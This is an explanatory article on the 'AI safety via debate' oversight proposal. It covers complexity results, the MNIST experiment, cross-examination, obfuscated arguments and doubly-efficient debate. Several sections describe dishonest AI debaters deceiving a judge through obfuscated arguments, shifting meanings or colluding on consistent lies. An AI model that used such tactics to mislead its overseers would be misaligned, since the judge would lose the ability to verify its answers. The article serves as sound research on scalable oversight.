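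Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start. An earlier American military programme put verified software, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, on real machines such as a crewed helicopter, and the software withstood sustained attacks by testers. Guaranteeing the safety of a power grid would be harder, but engineers can at least specify the permitted voltages and frequencies.

### Tasks without a specification

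Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit. Ma and colleagues point out that no formal guarantee can establish that a specification matches what somebody meant. In their benchmark, they could compare a specification with a known fix and human-written tests, but an overseer who asks for something new has neither.

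Much of what people ask of AI has no usable specification to audit. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a summary fair or a contract clause ambiguous. A neural network could stand in for the missing definition, as at level 4, but then the guarantee depends on whether the network has learned the right concept. Otherwise the overseer has to ask people some of the questions, and people have limited time and make mistakes.

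## Debate between two debaters of unlimited power

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue before a human judge and rewarding whichever one the judge prefers. A lawyer with no time to read a whole contract can still judge a single clause if someone points to the right one, and in debate a second AI system does the pointing. The provers in this setting are called debaters, and the judge is the verifier.

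### The protocol

Both debaters see a question, and each gives an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge reads the exchange and names a winner. Irving and colleagues suggest instructing the judge to choose the debater who "said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate.

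"AI Safety via Debate" uses the choice of a holiday as an example. Alice, who makes and defends a claim, says that Alaska is the best destination. Bob, who challenges it, proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, Bob wins, because Bali was a good enough objection to Alaska.

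A debate therefore follows one line of argument and leaves out most of what bears on the question, such as Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. The judge has to rely on the debaters to pick the line that decides the question. Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

Suppose Alice claims that there are 9 primes up to 20, when there are really 8. She must split the count, so she says there are 5 up to 10 and 4 from 11 to 20. The judge checks that 5 + 4 = 9. The 4 is correct, so Bob challenges the 5. Alice splits it into 3 primes up to 5 and 2 from 6 to 10, and Bob challenges the 2. She then claims one prime among 6, 7 and 8 and another among 9 and 10. Bob challenges the last claim, and Alice has to name the prime. She says 9, the judge notices that 9 = 3 × 3, and Bob wins. Alice could have put the extra prime in a different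 range, but she had to put it somewhere for her sums to add up.

The same game works for counting the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰. It takes about 100 rounds, and the judge does some addition and tests whether one number is prime. The fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would need roughly 2⁵⁰ steps, about a million billion.

### Why debate decides exactly PSPACE

In the formal version, a polynomial-time algorithm H replaces the human judge. It receives the question q and everything the debaters have said, and outputs 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob does. The debaters can run any computation, however long it takes.

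Suppose Alice makes a single statement x and Bob says nothing. She can win exactly when there is an x with H(q, x) = 1, which is the definition of NP. If Bob may reply with a statement y, she needs an x such that H(q, x, y) = 1 for all y. Every further exchange adds another "there is" (∃) for Alice and another "for all" (∀) for Bob:

∃x₁ ∀y₁ ∃x₂ ∀y₂ … H(q, x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …) = 1.

A small version of the puzzle game shows how the judge can decide such a statement from one line of play. There are three clues: "x is yes or y is yes", "y is no or z is yes", and "y is yes or z is no". Alice sets x, Bob sets y, and Alice sets z. She claims that she can make all three clues hold whatever Bob does. The game has eight possible endings:

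| Alice sets x | Bob sets y | If Alice sets z to yes | If Alice sets z to no |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | Alice wins | Bob wins |
| yes | no | Bob wins | Alice wins |
| no | yes | Alice wins | Bob wins |
| no | no | Bob wins | Bob wins |

Alice's claim is true because she can set x to yes and then give z the same value Bob gave y. If Bob chooses no, the judge sees the values yes, no, no, checks three clues and declares Alice the winner without looking at the other seven endings. The judge would learn little from a randomly chosen ending, since Bob wins five of the eight. If Alice had to set z before Bob set y, her claim would be false, because Bob could always win by giving y the opposite value.

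To show that debate can decide every problem in PSPACE, take a program that solves the problem with a polynomial amount of memory. A snapshot records the contents of the program's memory and its current place in the code, which together determine what it does next. If a snapshot takes S bits, there are at most 2^S possible snapshots. A program that returned to an earlier snapshot would loop forever, so this one must finish within 2^S steps. Assume that it clears its memory when it finishes, so that there is only one "yes" snapshot, and that it then stays in its final snapshot. The answer is then yes exactly when the program gets from its starting snapshot to the "yes" snapshot in 2^S steps.

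R(u, v, k) is the claim that the program gets from snapshot u to snapshot v in 2^k steps. For k ≥ 1, it is true exactly when some midpoint w makes both R(u, w, k − 1) and R(w, v, k − 1) true. "Both" is a "for all" over the two halves, so this condition has the form of one exchange in a debate, in which Alice names w and Bob chooses which half she must defend next. Each exchange halves the number of steps in dispute. After S exchanges, one step is left, and the judge runs it.

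If Alice's original claim is true, she names the real midpoint each time, so both halves are always true and she wins whichever one Bob chooses. If the claim is false, at least one half is false whatever midpoint she names. Bob chooses a false half each time, so the judge finally checks a step that the program would not take. There are S exchanges of about S bits each, so the judge's work is polynomial.

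Debate can't decide anything outside PSPACE, because a backtracking search can solve any game in about as much memory as the transcript takes up (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues 2020, *Writeup*, footnote). The search tries each possible statement in turn. On Alice's turns it records a win for her if at least one continuation leads to her winning, and on Bob's turns only if all of them do. It can erase each line of play before starting the next, so it needs memory only for the current transcript, a few notes on each turn and the judge's calculation. The search may take exponential time, but PSPACE doesn't limit time.

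Unlike the single-prover theorem IP = PSPACE, this result still holds when a step of the program is an oracle query, because the halving argument does not depend on how a step is computed.

### What the theorem assumes

The honest debater needs unlimited power. Alice has to know what the program's memory contains after 2⁹⁹ steps to defend a true claim about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, and if the claim is false, Bob has to know which half of it is false to defeat it. Extra power does not help a dishonest debater against a perfect opponent, because the opponent's winning strategy works against every reply. But if both debaters have limited power, a false argument can survive because neither can find its flaw.

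The debaters can be far more capable than the judge, without limit, but the honest debater must be at least as capable as the dishonest one. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) describes the assumption as two models of equal ability, one of which is truthful, and comments that this "may not be realistic". Irving and colleagues would use the same neural network for both sides, which makes their abilities fairly equal but does not make either side truthful. For truthfulness they rely on the zero-sum reward, which gives Bob a reason to expose Alice's lie because he wins by doing so. They considered rewarding both debaters for honest behaviour instead, but then the two could agree on a consistent set of lies.

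Both debaters must also play optimally. In the small game, Alice can lose a true claim by setting x to no at the start. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* points out that such a result means the answer is right when both debaters play optimally, not that the judge could have verified it. A judge who has to check an answer directly, without relying on anyone's good play, can handle only problems in NP. Debate's reliance on optimal play distinguishes it from machine-checked proofs in Lean, which are valid even if the prover is incompetent. Irving and colleagues accept that no practical system will play perfectly. They hope that debaters close to optimal play will sometimes miss arguments but not mislead on purpose, and call this hope "far from a solid argument".

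Finally, the judge must judge the last step correctly. A judge who thought that 9 was prime would have ruled for Alice, even though Bob had made every challenge correctly. Irving and colleagues worry especially about belief bias, people's tendency to rate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. The judge must also be able to see the evidence, since debaters can't usefully argue about a coin toss if nobody reveals the coin.

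Even with a perfect judge, the halving game can fail when each step of a simulation includes some randomness, because a dishonest Alice can choose the random outcomes so that every step looks plausible but the final result is extremely improbable. The theorem holds if all the random choices are fixed in advance, but Irving and colleagues doubt that real systems could learn to play the resulting game.

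### The 2018 image experiment

Language models could not sustain a serious debate in 2018, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few bright pixels chosen at random. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four.

Both debaters saw the whole image, but the judge saw only the pixels they revealed. One debater had to argue for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing one bright pixel at a time, up to a total of four or six. They could not misreport a pixel, but the liar could choose misleading ones. The judge then decided which of the two digits better fitted the revealed pixels. A search program, not a trained network, chose each pixel after trying 10,000 continuations against the judge.

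The liar could try all nine wrong digits in separate games and needed to win only one. Even so, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images with six pixels and 85.2% with four. In these games, the liar had to name the false digit before the first pixel was revealed. Without this requirement, the liar won if the judge settled on any wrong digit, and the honest debater's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. With six pixels and the lie fixed in advance, the honest debater won 90.4% of games when it moved second and 87.4% when it moved first.

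Most of the successful lies passed off another digit as an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is because the debaters could reveal only bright pixels. An honest debater therefore could not disprove an 8 by showing a dark spot where an 8 would have a stroke.

Although half of the pixels came from a debater trying to deceive the judge, the judge did much better than with random pixels. This is encouraging, but the debaters had an advantage because they could see the picture, not because they reasoned better. Irving and colleagues deliberately substituted access to the picture for better reasoning, because in 2018 few systems were more capable than people. According to *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), Vojtěch Kovařík later used debate to train an image classifier.

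Irving and colleagues also played an informal version with people, in which the debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and could each reveal one pixel. They found it extremely difficult to lie. Alice could describe the colour of any pixel without revealing it. If she lied, Bob could reveal that pixel and win, so if he didn't, he effectively admitted she was right.

### Questioning copies of the opponent

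The halving game requires Alice to state in full the snapshot of the computation at each midpoint. If a snapshot is too long for the judge to read, Alice can only describe it, and her description may fit many snapshots. She can then wait to see which half of the computation Bob challenges and claim she meant a snapshot that makes that half true.

Barnes and colleagues ran into an everyday form of this problem in 2019, when people at OpenAI debated physics puzzles. One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg floating in a full tub, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but that does not show that the total displacement increases. If it means the ice and the air together, its displacement does not increase. The debater switched between the two meanings depending on the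 challenge.

Their remedy is cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy does not know what anyone has said since. Bob can ask a copy of Alice what she meant by "the iceberg" and then attack the part of the argument that her answer makes false. If different copies give different answers, he can show the contradiction to the judge. With a language model, this only requires deleting part of the debate from the model's context, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues pointed out in 2023.

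Cross-examination extends debate to all of NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs of exponential length that a computer can check in exponential time. NEXP contains PSPACE and is probably much larger. A typical NEXP problem is the logic puzzle with 2¹⁰⁰ variables instead of 100. It has too many clues to write down, but a short program can compute any clue from its number. Alice claims that this puzzle has a solution, which would be far too long to show to the judge.

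Without cross-examination, Bob could name a clue and ask Alice for the values of its three variables, but she could make up three values that satisfy the clue and different ones for the next clue. With cross-examination, the judge asks three separate copies of Alice for one value each. Each copy hears only the number of its variable, not which clue Bob named. If the copies always give the same answer to the same question, their answers amount to one fixed list of 2¹⁰⁰ values, even though nobody writes it down. If the puzzle has no solution, that list breaks at least one clue. Bob finds that clue, and the judge needs only three answers to confirm that he is right. If the puzzle has a solution, all of Alice's copies answer from the same one, so Bob cannot find a clue that their answers break.

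Alice might make her copies answer at random to avoid committing herself. The judge can counter this by asking many copies each question and ruling against her if any two disagree.

This demands even more of the debaters than the original game, because Bob has to find one broken clue among an exponential number. Barnes and colleagues also suspect that the game has no equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side could improve on. They compare it to rock-paper-scissors between teams of two identical players. Team-mates lose unless they make the same move, but they have no secret way to agree on one. Any rule that lets a player predict a team-mate also lets the other team predict them both. If they are right that there is no equilibrium, training might never converge.

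### How much the judge has to read

A polynomial amount of reading can still be far too much for a person, so *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits the judge has to look at. The debate query complexity of a problem is the smallest number of bits, from the question and transcript together, that lets the judge decide correctly in every case under the best debate protocol.

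The basic result concerns circuits, which are networks of simple gates such as AND and OR, each with two inputs. Suppose Alice claims that a circuit with s gates outputs 0 for a given input. She writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate he says is wrong. The judge reads the number of that gate, which takes log₂(s) bits, and three of Alice's values: the gate's output and its two inputs. Bob wins if the output doesn't follow from the inputs, for example if Alice wrote that an AND gate with inputs 1 and 1 outputs 0. He also wins if he names the final gate and Alice gave its output as 1, contradicting her claim. Otherwise Alice wins. This works because the final output is correct if every gate is, so a false claim must contain at least one gate that fails the check.

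The judge therefore reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. For a circuit with 2²⁰ (1,048,576) gates, this limit is 23 bits. Doubling the number of gates raises it by one bit, and for a trillion gates it is 43 bits.

The same trick shortens the check in any debate with a polynomial-time judge. After the ordinary debate, Alice writes out the judge's calculation gate by gate, and Bob points to one gate for the judge to check. The size of the calculation is polynomial in n, so its logarithm is at most a constant times log n. Checking any problem in PSPACE therefore takes only on the order of log n bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a converse, that any problem with such a short check can be solved in PSPACE if the solver is given a polynomial-length set of hints for each length of question.

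If the answer depends on every one of the n bits in the question, the judge must read at least about log₂(n) bits. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each one based on the ones before, can reach fewer than 2^ℓ different positions across all possible debates, and these must include all n bits of the question. Letting the judge choose at random lowers the minimum by at most three bits if the judge may err no more than a third of the time.

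That seems to conflict with an older theorem. In *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) showed that a judge who makes some random choices can decide any problem in PSPACE after reading a constant number of bits of the debate. But their count excludes the question itself, which the judge may read in full.

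The 2026 paper gives the example of a question a million bits long, which would need "around 20 queries" however complex the problem is. This is too optimistic as a general figure, because "on the order of log n" allows any constant multiple of log n. If the judge's calculation takes n³ gates, the formula gives 63 bits, which is still very little to read.

But the count leaves out most of the work. In the circuit example, someone has to produce a transcript of more than a million bits, and the definition doesn't limit its length. The judge also has to know how the circuit is wired to tell which two values feed into the gate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list two open problems: what happens when the verifier is an opaque system such as a large language model, and how questions about human values would affect the count. Bits are also a poor measure of human effort, because reading the output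 of an AND gate takes a moment, while deciding whether a clause is ambiguous may take a lawyer an afternoon, even though the answer is also a single bit.

The count also excludes the debaters' computing time. Bob can find a wrong gate among a million by repeating the calculation, which takes an ordinary computer a fraction of a second. In a dispute about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, he may have to follow 2⁹⁹ of them to learn which half to challenge, and no computer can do that.

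## False arguments whose flaw neither debater can find

A dishonest Alice can exploit the limits on Bob's computing power by making an obfuscated argument, which is a false argument whose flaw neither debater can feasibly locate. Both debaters may know that the conclusion is wrong, but Bob has to challenge one particular step, and he can only guess which.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that they could apparently build a false argument whose flaw neither debater could find for every physics question they had been using in debates between people. The easiest example to follow comes from arithmetic.

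### A number that is certainly not prime

Some fast tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. If p is an odd prime, then 2^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. So if 91 were prime, 2⁹⁰ would leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 91. But 2¹² leaves a remainder of 1, because 2¹² = 4,096 = 45 × 91 + 1, and 2⁹⁰ = (2¹²)⁷ × 2⁶, so 2⁹⁰ leaves a remainder of 2⁶ = 64. This proves that 91 is not prime without revealing that its factors are 7 and 13. The Miller–Rabin test, which refines this idea, takes a moment on a number with hundreds of digits.

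Finding the factors can be far harder. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for ordinary computers, and the RSA encryption system relies on this.

Suppose the debate is about a 617-digit number x, the product of two secret primes of about 309 digits each. Both debaters run a fast primality test and know that x is composite, but Alice claims it is prime. A composite number always has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so she only has to argue that no number from 2 to √x divides x. She splits that range into ten intervals and claims that each contains no factor. Only her claim about the interval containing the smaller prime is false, and neither debater knows which interval that is.

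Bob has to pick one. If he picks a true claim, Alice can defend it honestly to the end, and she wins. If he picks the false one, she cuts that interval into ten, and he has to guess again. As long as she places the boundaries so that every interval looks equally likely to hold the factor, his chance of guessing right is one in ten each time. His chance of guessing right every time is one in a thousand over three rounds and one in a million over six. Getting down to a single number would take about 308 rounds. If the judge could try a billion possible factors at the end, Bob would need only nine fewer rounds.

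*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) points out that with q subclaims per round and d rounds, Bob has a 1/q^d chance of succeeding by guessing. On average, he would need q^d debates to catch Alice once.

Cross-examination, which stopped debaters from shifting the meaning of "the iceberg", doesn't help here. Whichever interval Bob asks about, every copy of Alice answers that it contains no factor, so he has no contradiction to expose. Alice isn't concealing the factor, because she doesn't know it either.

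### How the problem appeared among people

Barnes and Christiano came across obfuscation while trying to make debate work with human debaters and judges. The first judges they recruited online were often inattentive or reasoned poorly, so they added a screening test. To pass, a candidate had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. The physics requirement kept out people who might have solved the debate problems on their own. If a question was ambiguous, a separate person who did not see the debate decided what it meant.

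Dishonest debaters exploited one weakness in the rules after another, and the researchers changed the rules in response:

| What the dishonest debater did | New rule |
|---|---|
| Gave vague answers and steered away from weak points | Both debaters state explicit claims and objections, and the next round is about one of them |
| Made true claims that were misleading together | Every round includes the question of which answer those claims better support |
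| Changed the meaning of a statement later | The opponent can cross-examine an earlier copy of the debater |
| Returned to the same question again and again | Choosing the next claim costs a debater a small part of the score |
| Slightly overstated a probability | Debaters earn points for accurate probabilities instead of for winning |

The last rule removes an incentive to exaggerate. If the right probability is 98% and a dishonest debater says 99.99%, the dishonest answer will look slightly better the 98% of the time that the event happens, so a debater trained only to win would learn to exaggerate. The new scoring penalizes the rare misses enough that exaggerating no longer helps.

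Nobody can save a copy of a human debater, so a teammate who had read the debate only up to the disputed statement answered the cross-examination questions instead.

None of these changes eliminated obfuscated arguments. Barnes and Christiano drew several of these arguments as trees, including ones about the iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each claim in a tree rests on the claims below it. At the early branches, nobody could tell which half of the tree contained the mistake, and there seemed to be no easier way to find it than to examine every claim.

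This evidence comes from worked examples rather than measured win rates. When a reader asked whether other physicists had tried to find the flaws, the answer was "not systematically", so a better expert might have found some of them. Still, the debaters were not using cryptography or any other problem chosen for its difficulty, which suggests obfuscation could arise in ordinary subjects too.

### Spreading one flaw over many claims

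Alice doesn't need to know much to build an obfuscated argument. Suppose she wants to defend a false claim F. She picks some statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and argues:

1. A is true.
2. A implies F.

Suppose a debater argues for a false claim F in two steps, where step 1 is A and step 2 is "A implies F". In logic, "A implies F" is false only if A is true and F is false. So if A is false, only step 1 is wrong, and if A is true, only step 2 is wrong. Anyone who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which step is wrong.

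She then defends each step in the same way, using two more uncertain statements, B and C. This produces four claims, of which exactly one is false:

| If the facts are | The false claim is |
|---|---|
| A false, B true | B implies A |
| A false, B false | (B implies A) implies A |
| A true, C true | C implies (A implies F) |
| A true, C false | (C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F) |

After ten levels there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false. An honest Bob can say only that any given claim is about 99.9% likely to be true.

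Alice looks for a subclaim that would probably be true if her answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The subclaim should be substantial enough to help her case and sound like something an honest debater would say. After she has repeated this many times, either she is defending something true or she has collected enough plausible false assumptions to support her answer.

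### Why the PSPACE theorem still holds

If Bob had unlimited computing power, he would factor x, name the right interval in every round and win. The theorem that debate can decide every problem in PSPACE assumes such debaters, so the example doesn't contradict it. The question itself is easy, since the fast test answers it, but Bob has to refute the argument Alice chose.

The theorem had encouraged the hope that debaters with limited power might use compact ways of thinking about a problem to find the right path through an argument far too large to write down. Barnes and Christiano came to think this was too optimistic. They argue that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, a class like NP except that the checker may toss coins and has a small chance of error. The judge can then trust about as much as a debater could prove by writing the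 whole argument out, so debate loses the huge advantage of following a single path.

### Why the judge cannot simply reject long arguments

A judge who rules against any long argument that might contain a flaw would also reject some correct arguments. These can be just as long, and a dishonest Bob can always say that there must be a mistake somewhere.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and fails if any one of them is wrong. Every step is right in the honest version, but one is wrong in the obfuscated version. A judge who checks 20 steps of the obfuscated version at random will miss the error 98% of the time. If the judge began by thinking the two versions equally likely, 20 clean checks would raise the probability that the argument is honest from 50% to about 50.5%. With only these checks, the protocol can't be both sound and complete for such arguments, because the judge must either accept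 false ones or reject true ones.

The honest trees that Barnes and Christiano drew for comparison had this problem. Two of them already contained around 30 claims each with less than half filled in. Where the debaters disagreed about a final claim, the largest difference was between about 100% and 96%. The judge would often have had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which is hard to expect from a judge who got an easy physics problem wrong.

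Sometimes the honest debater can explain why one argument deserves more trust than the other. In the prime-number debate, Bob could present the fast test with a proof that it works, and point out that checking this proof is much easier than factoring x. If nobody can find a mistake in an argument that is easy to check, there probably isn't one. Barnes and Christiano therefore doubt that this particular example would defeat debate in practice.

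A physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may correctly sense that Alice's approach is needlessly messy but be unable to justify that feeling to a layperson. One reader suggested holding a second debate about whether Alice's argument was obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step but worried that the second debate would depend on the same intuitions. An honest expert may also have to give an argument quite unlike the reasoning that led to the answer, so an unnatural argument isn't a reliable sign of dishonesty.

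### Iterated amplification

Iterated amplification is another proposal for overseeing capable AI. A person breaks a hard question into smaller ones, copies of an AI model answer those, and the person combines their answers. Developers then train a new model to give the combined answer directly, and use copies of it to help with harder questions. Proponents hope that people will need to understand only one small step at a time.

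In the primality example, the argument can be false even if no debater is dishonest. Suppose someone breaks "Is x prime?" into questions about whether each of a million intervals contains a factor. "No" is almost certainly the right answer for any one interval, so a model that can't factor x may say "no" every time. The person combines these sensible answers and concludes that x is prime, even if it is composite. Developers would then train the next model to repeat the mistake.

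Barnes described the general problem as a decomposition that includes questions the model can't answer. Such a tree of questions can look the same as a good one until someone works through all of it. If the model could reliably answer "I don't know", it would avoid the false conclusion about x, but the person would still need another way to answer the question. On ordinary questions, a model that assigns 99.9% probability to each of its answers has little reason to answer "I don't know".

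### Short arguments and robust ones

One possible solution is to accept only arguments short enough for random checking to find a flaw. These arguments can still be very long by human standards. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, an opponent who checks one step at random will find it about once in 1,000 debates, so a training run with a million debates would penalize that kind of argument about 1,000 times. If the argument had a million steps, the opponent would find the flaw about once in the whole run. But if there is enough computing power to check everything, the debaters might as well write out their full arguments and have a model trained to imitate human judges read them.

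A long argument can also be robust, meaning that it fails only if many of its steps are wrong. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that rests on a majority of published studies. Suppose there are 99 studies and Alice says that 66 support her. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 must be bad. Checking ten of the 66 at random would find a bad one about 96% of the time. If she says that only 50 support her, a single bad study could overturn the majority, and ten checks might have only a one in five chance of finding it.

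Under both restrictions, the judge must reject correct arguments that are long and fragile. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no justification short or robust enough to pass. They also note that experts can often be justifiably 90% confident in an answer but unable to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Their alternatives were to find a class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws, or reasons to trust what a model has learned from data without checking each answer by debate.

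Bob might instead be able to show that Alice is bluffing. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2024), in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, suggest letting him multiply two large primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether a given interval contains a factor of the result. He knows the factors, so he can catch her if she claims to know that the interval contains none. This doesn't work for every problem. In a proof-of-work puzzle, for example, the task is to find an input that a scrambling function turns into a required kind of output, and Bob can't make a puzzle he knows the answer to without solving one himself. The copy could also say that it doesn't know. That would count against Alice only if Bob's question was as hard as the real one, and Brown-Cohen and Irving did not know how to state this condition in a useful form.

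Later protocols make the debaters write out the whole argument, have Bob estimate probabilities instead of choosing a step, or let him object that an argument is too sensitive to small errors.

### Tests with language models

How often obfuscated arguments would arise in debates between AIs is an important empirical question. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), a plan for arguing that a system trained by debate is safe, lists the absence of such arguments as a key assumption.

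In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models on a game in which one model splits a claim into subclaims and another estimates how likely each is to be true. The questions were about long reading passages. Training barely worked at any of the three model sizes, from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. In a sample debate after training, the subclaims strayed from the original question and the estimates stayed near 50%. Guan and Hou kept the debates shallow, built no set of arguments with hidden flaws and did not measure obfuscation. Their results show how hard it is to train small models on this game, but provide almost no evidence about whether stronger models would obfuscate.

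*Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* (2026) had more success training models to debate competition mathematics, but its debates consisted only of a proposed solution and criticism of it, with nothing split into subclaims. In the failure it found, harsh, unfounded criticism swayed the judge.

In 2025 Irving wrote that the oversight experiments since Barnes and Christiano's had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem". This seems right, since flaws are probably easy to find if every subclaim is about a passage that a debater can reread. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, noted in a call for new experiments that recent human studies had not used cross-examination, which was part of the 2020 design. A good test would need questions with long arguments, debaters skilled enough to construct misleading ones, and an independent way to locate the flaw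 afterwards.

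## Debate with a fully written-out argument

An obfuscated argument depends on claims that neither debater can check. In their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule out such claims by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. If the argument is false, an honest Bob can always find a wrong step, even if Alice has unlimited computing power. The drawback is how much Alice has to write.

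### What the definition requires

Suppose answering a question takes T steps, each of which is either a simple operation, such as comparing two symbols, or a yes-or-no question to human judgement. The efficiency of a debate protocol depends on the time P an honest debater needs, the time V the judge needs, and the number q of questions the judge puts to human judgement. The protocol has completeness c if an honest Alice running in time P wins with probability at least c when her claim is true. It has soundness s if an honest Bob running in time P keeps her chance of winning to at most s when her claim is false. In both cases the dishonest opponent may have unlimited computing time. The protocol is doubly efficient if P is polynomial in the length of the input, V grows at most linearly with the length of the input and of a single question to human judgement, and q grows more slowly than the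 input, or ideally not at all.

In the PSPACE theorem, the honest debater also has unlimited time. Here it needs little more time than it takes to answer the original question. This partly answers the objection in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate requires two models of equal ability, because Alice can be far faster than Bob. But both debaters still have to predict accurately how people would answer each question. They can make any number of predictions without using any human time, and the definition does not assume that they report these predictions honestly.

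### Write, point, check

The debaters and the judge first agree on a procedure for answering the question. The debate then has three stages:

1. Alice writes a transcript of the procedure, including her prediction of every human answer.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the earlier entries on which it relies.
3. The judge reads only those entries and checks the step, asking human judgement at most one question. If the step is right, Alice wins. Otherwise Bob wins.

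This is the check that a judge can use on a circuit, with human judgements added to the AND and OR gates.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that such a protocol could help developers train models to draft long contracts. A human rater would need to see only a few sentences, however long the contract was. Suppose a contract has 400 clauses, and the agreed procedure asks whether each clause is ambiguous and whether each pair of clauses conflicts. That makes 80,200 questions, and a lawyer who spent two minutes on each would need about 2,700 hours. Alice predicts the lawyer's answers instead. She writes "no" 80,200 times and concludes that the contract is sound. If clause 112 requires payment within 30 days and clause 287 allows 60, Bob points to her answer for that pair. The lawyer reads the two clauses, sees the conflict, and Alice loses. With 800 clauses, Alice would write 320,400 answers,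 but the lawyer would still answer only one question.

Bob can always find the first wrong entry, if there is one, by carrying out the procedure himself and comparing his transcript with Alice's from the beginning. At the first difference, everything the step relies on matches his own work, so her entry must be wrong. If there is no difference, her conclusion is the same as his and therefore correct. Alice can use unlimited computing power to choose where to put an error, but she cannot reach a false conclusion without one.

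In the debate about the 617-digit number x, Alice could no longer claim in a single step that an interval contains no factor of x, because nobody can judge that directly. She would have to write out about 10³⁰⁸ trial divisions. If the agreed procedure were the fast primality test instead, the transcript would have about 2,000 rounds of squaring and taking remainders, which Bob could repeat in a moment.

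The theorem covers any problem that a procedure can solve in T steps when human judgement gives fixed answers. If each question to human judgement has length l, honest debaters need time of order T log T and the judge needs time of order l log T. People answer a constant number of questions, regardless of T. The proof uses cross-examination, which also lets the judge read selected parts of the transcript.

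Without cross-examination, the halving game gives a similar result. If the procedure uses S bits of memory, the judge needs time of order S log T, and the other two quantities stay the same. The best single-prover method that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite needs verifier time of order S² times powers of log T, and it does not work when the procedure consults human judgement.

### A working version for computer programs

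*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to companies that train neural networks for customers. If two companies return different results, each sends cryptographic fingerprints of its intermediate states to a referee. The referee finds the first training step where the fingerprints differ, then the first operation in that step where they differ, and recomputes only that operation. This takes about a hundredth of the computing needed to run the model. A cryptographic proof from a single company would take at least 10,000 times as much computing as the computation it proves.

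With fingerprints, the companies also don't have to store a full transcript. They keep occasional checkpoints and rerun only the disputed stretch, which comes to less than 6% of the training if they save 20 checkpoints at each level of the search. But soundness becomes computational, because a company that could make two different states with the same fingerprint might be able to cheat. At least one company must also be honest, or the referee will accept a wrong result.

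Honest companies must get numbers that match to the last bit, but different graphics chips may add numbers in different orders and so round them differently. Arun and colleagues wrote operations that fix the order, which made a Llama model with a billion parameters about 60% slower. Nobody can make human judgement repeatable in this way. Two lawyers may disagree about whether a clause is ambiguous, and the same lawyer may change her mind a week later.

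### When people disagree

To allow for disagreement among raters, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat each human answer as if it came from a rater picked at random. Their example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The procedure leaves out any study with a clear methodological flaw, and Alice predicts that 75% of raters would find one in a particular study. If Bob disagrees, he stops the debate. The judge then asks many raters, and Alice wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 75%.

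If Bob accepts the 75%, the review still has to include the study or leave it out. Alice can't decide which, because she could then steer the outcome, as a dishonest debater could in the halving game with random steps. The debaters therefore draw a random number together. A copy of each debater names a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and they add the two and drop any whole part. If the copies name 0.62 and 0.71, the result is 0.33. This is below 0.75, so the transcript records a flaw and the review leaves the study out. The result is uniformly random as long as at least one copy chooses at random.

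Small errors in the probabilities can add up over a long transcript, so the theorem also requires the procedure to be K-Lipschitz. Write M^O(x) for the result of procedure M on question x when human judgement is O, and let O′ be any other judgement. The condition is

max over x of |P(M^O(x) = 1) − P(M^O′(x) = 1)| < K × max over z of |P(O(z) = 1) − P(O′(z) = 1)|,

where z ranges over the possible questions to people. If no single probability is off by more than ε, the probability of the final answer is off by less than Kε.

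Suppose 1,000 people answer a yes-or-no question in a survey, and each answer is recorded wrongly with probability 0.1%. The expected share of "yes" answers changes by at most 0.1 percentage points. But a calculation of whether the number of "yes" answers is odd gives the wrong result about 43% of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that there is almost no point in computing anything so sensitive to small errors from human answers.

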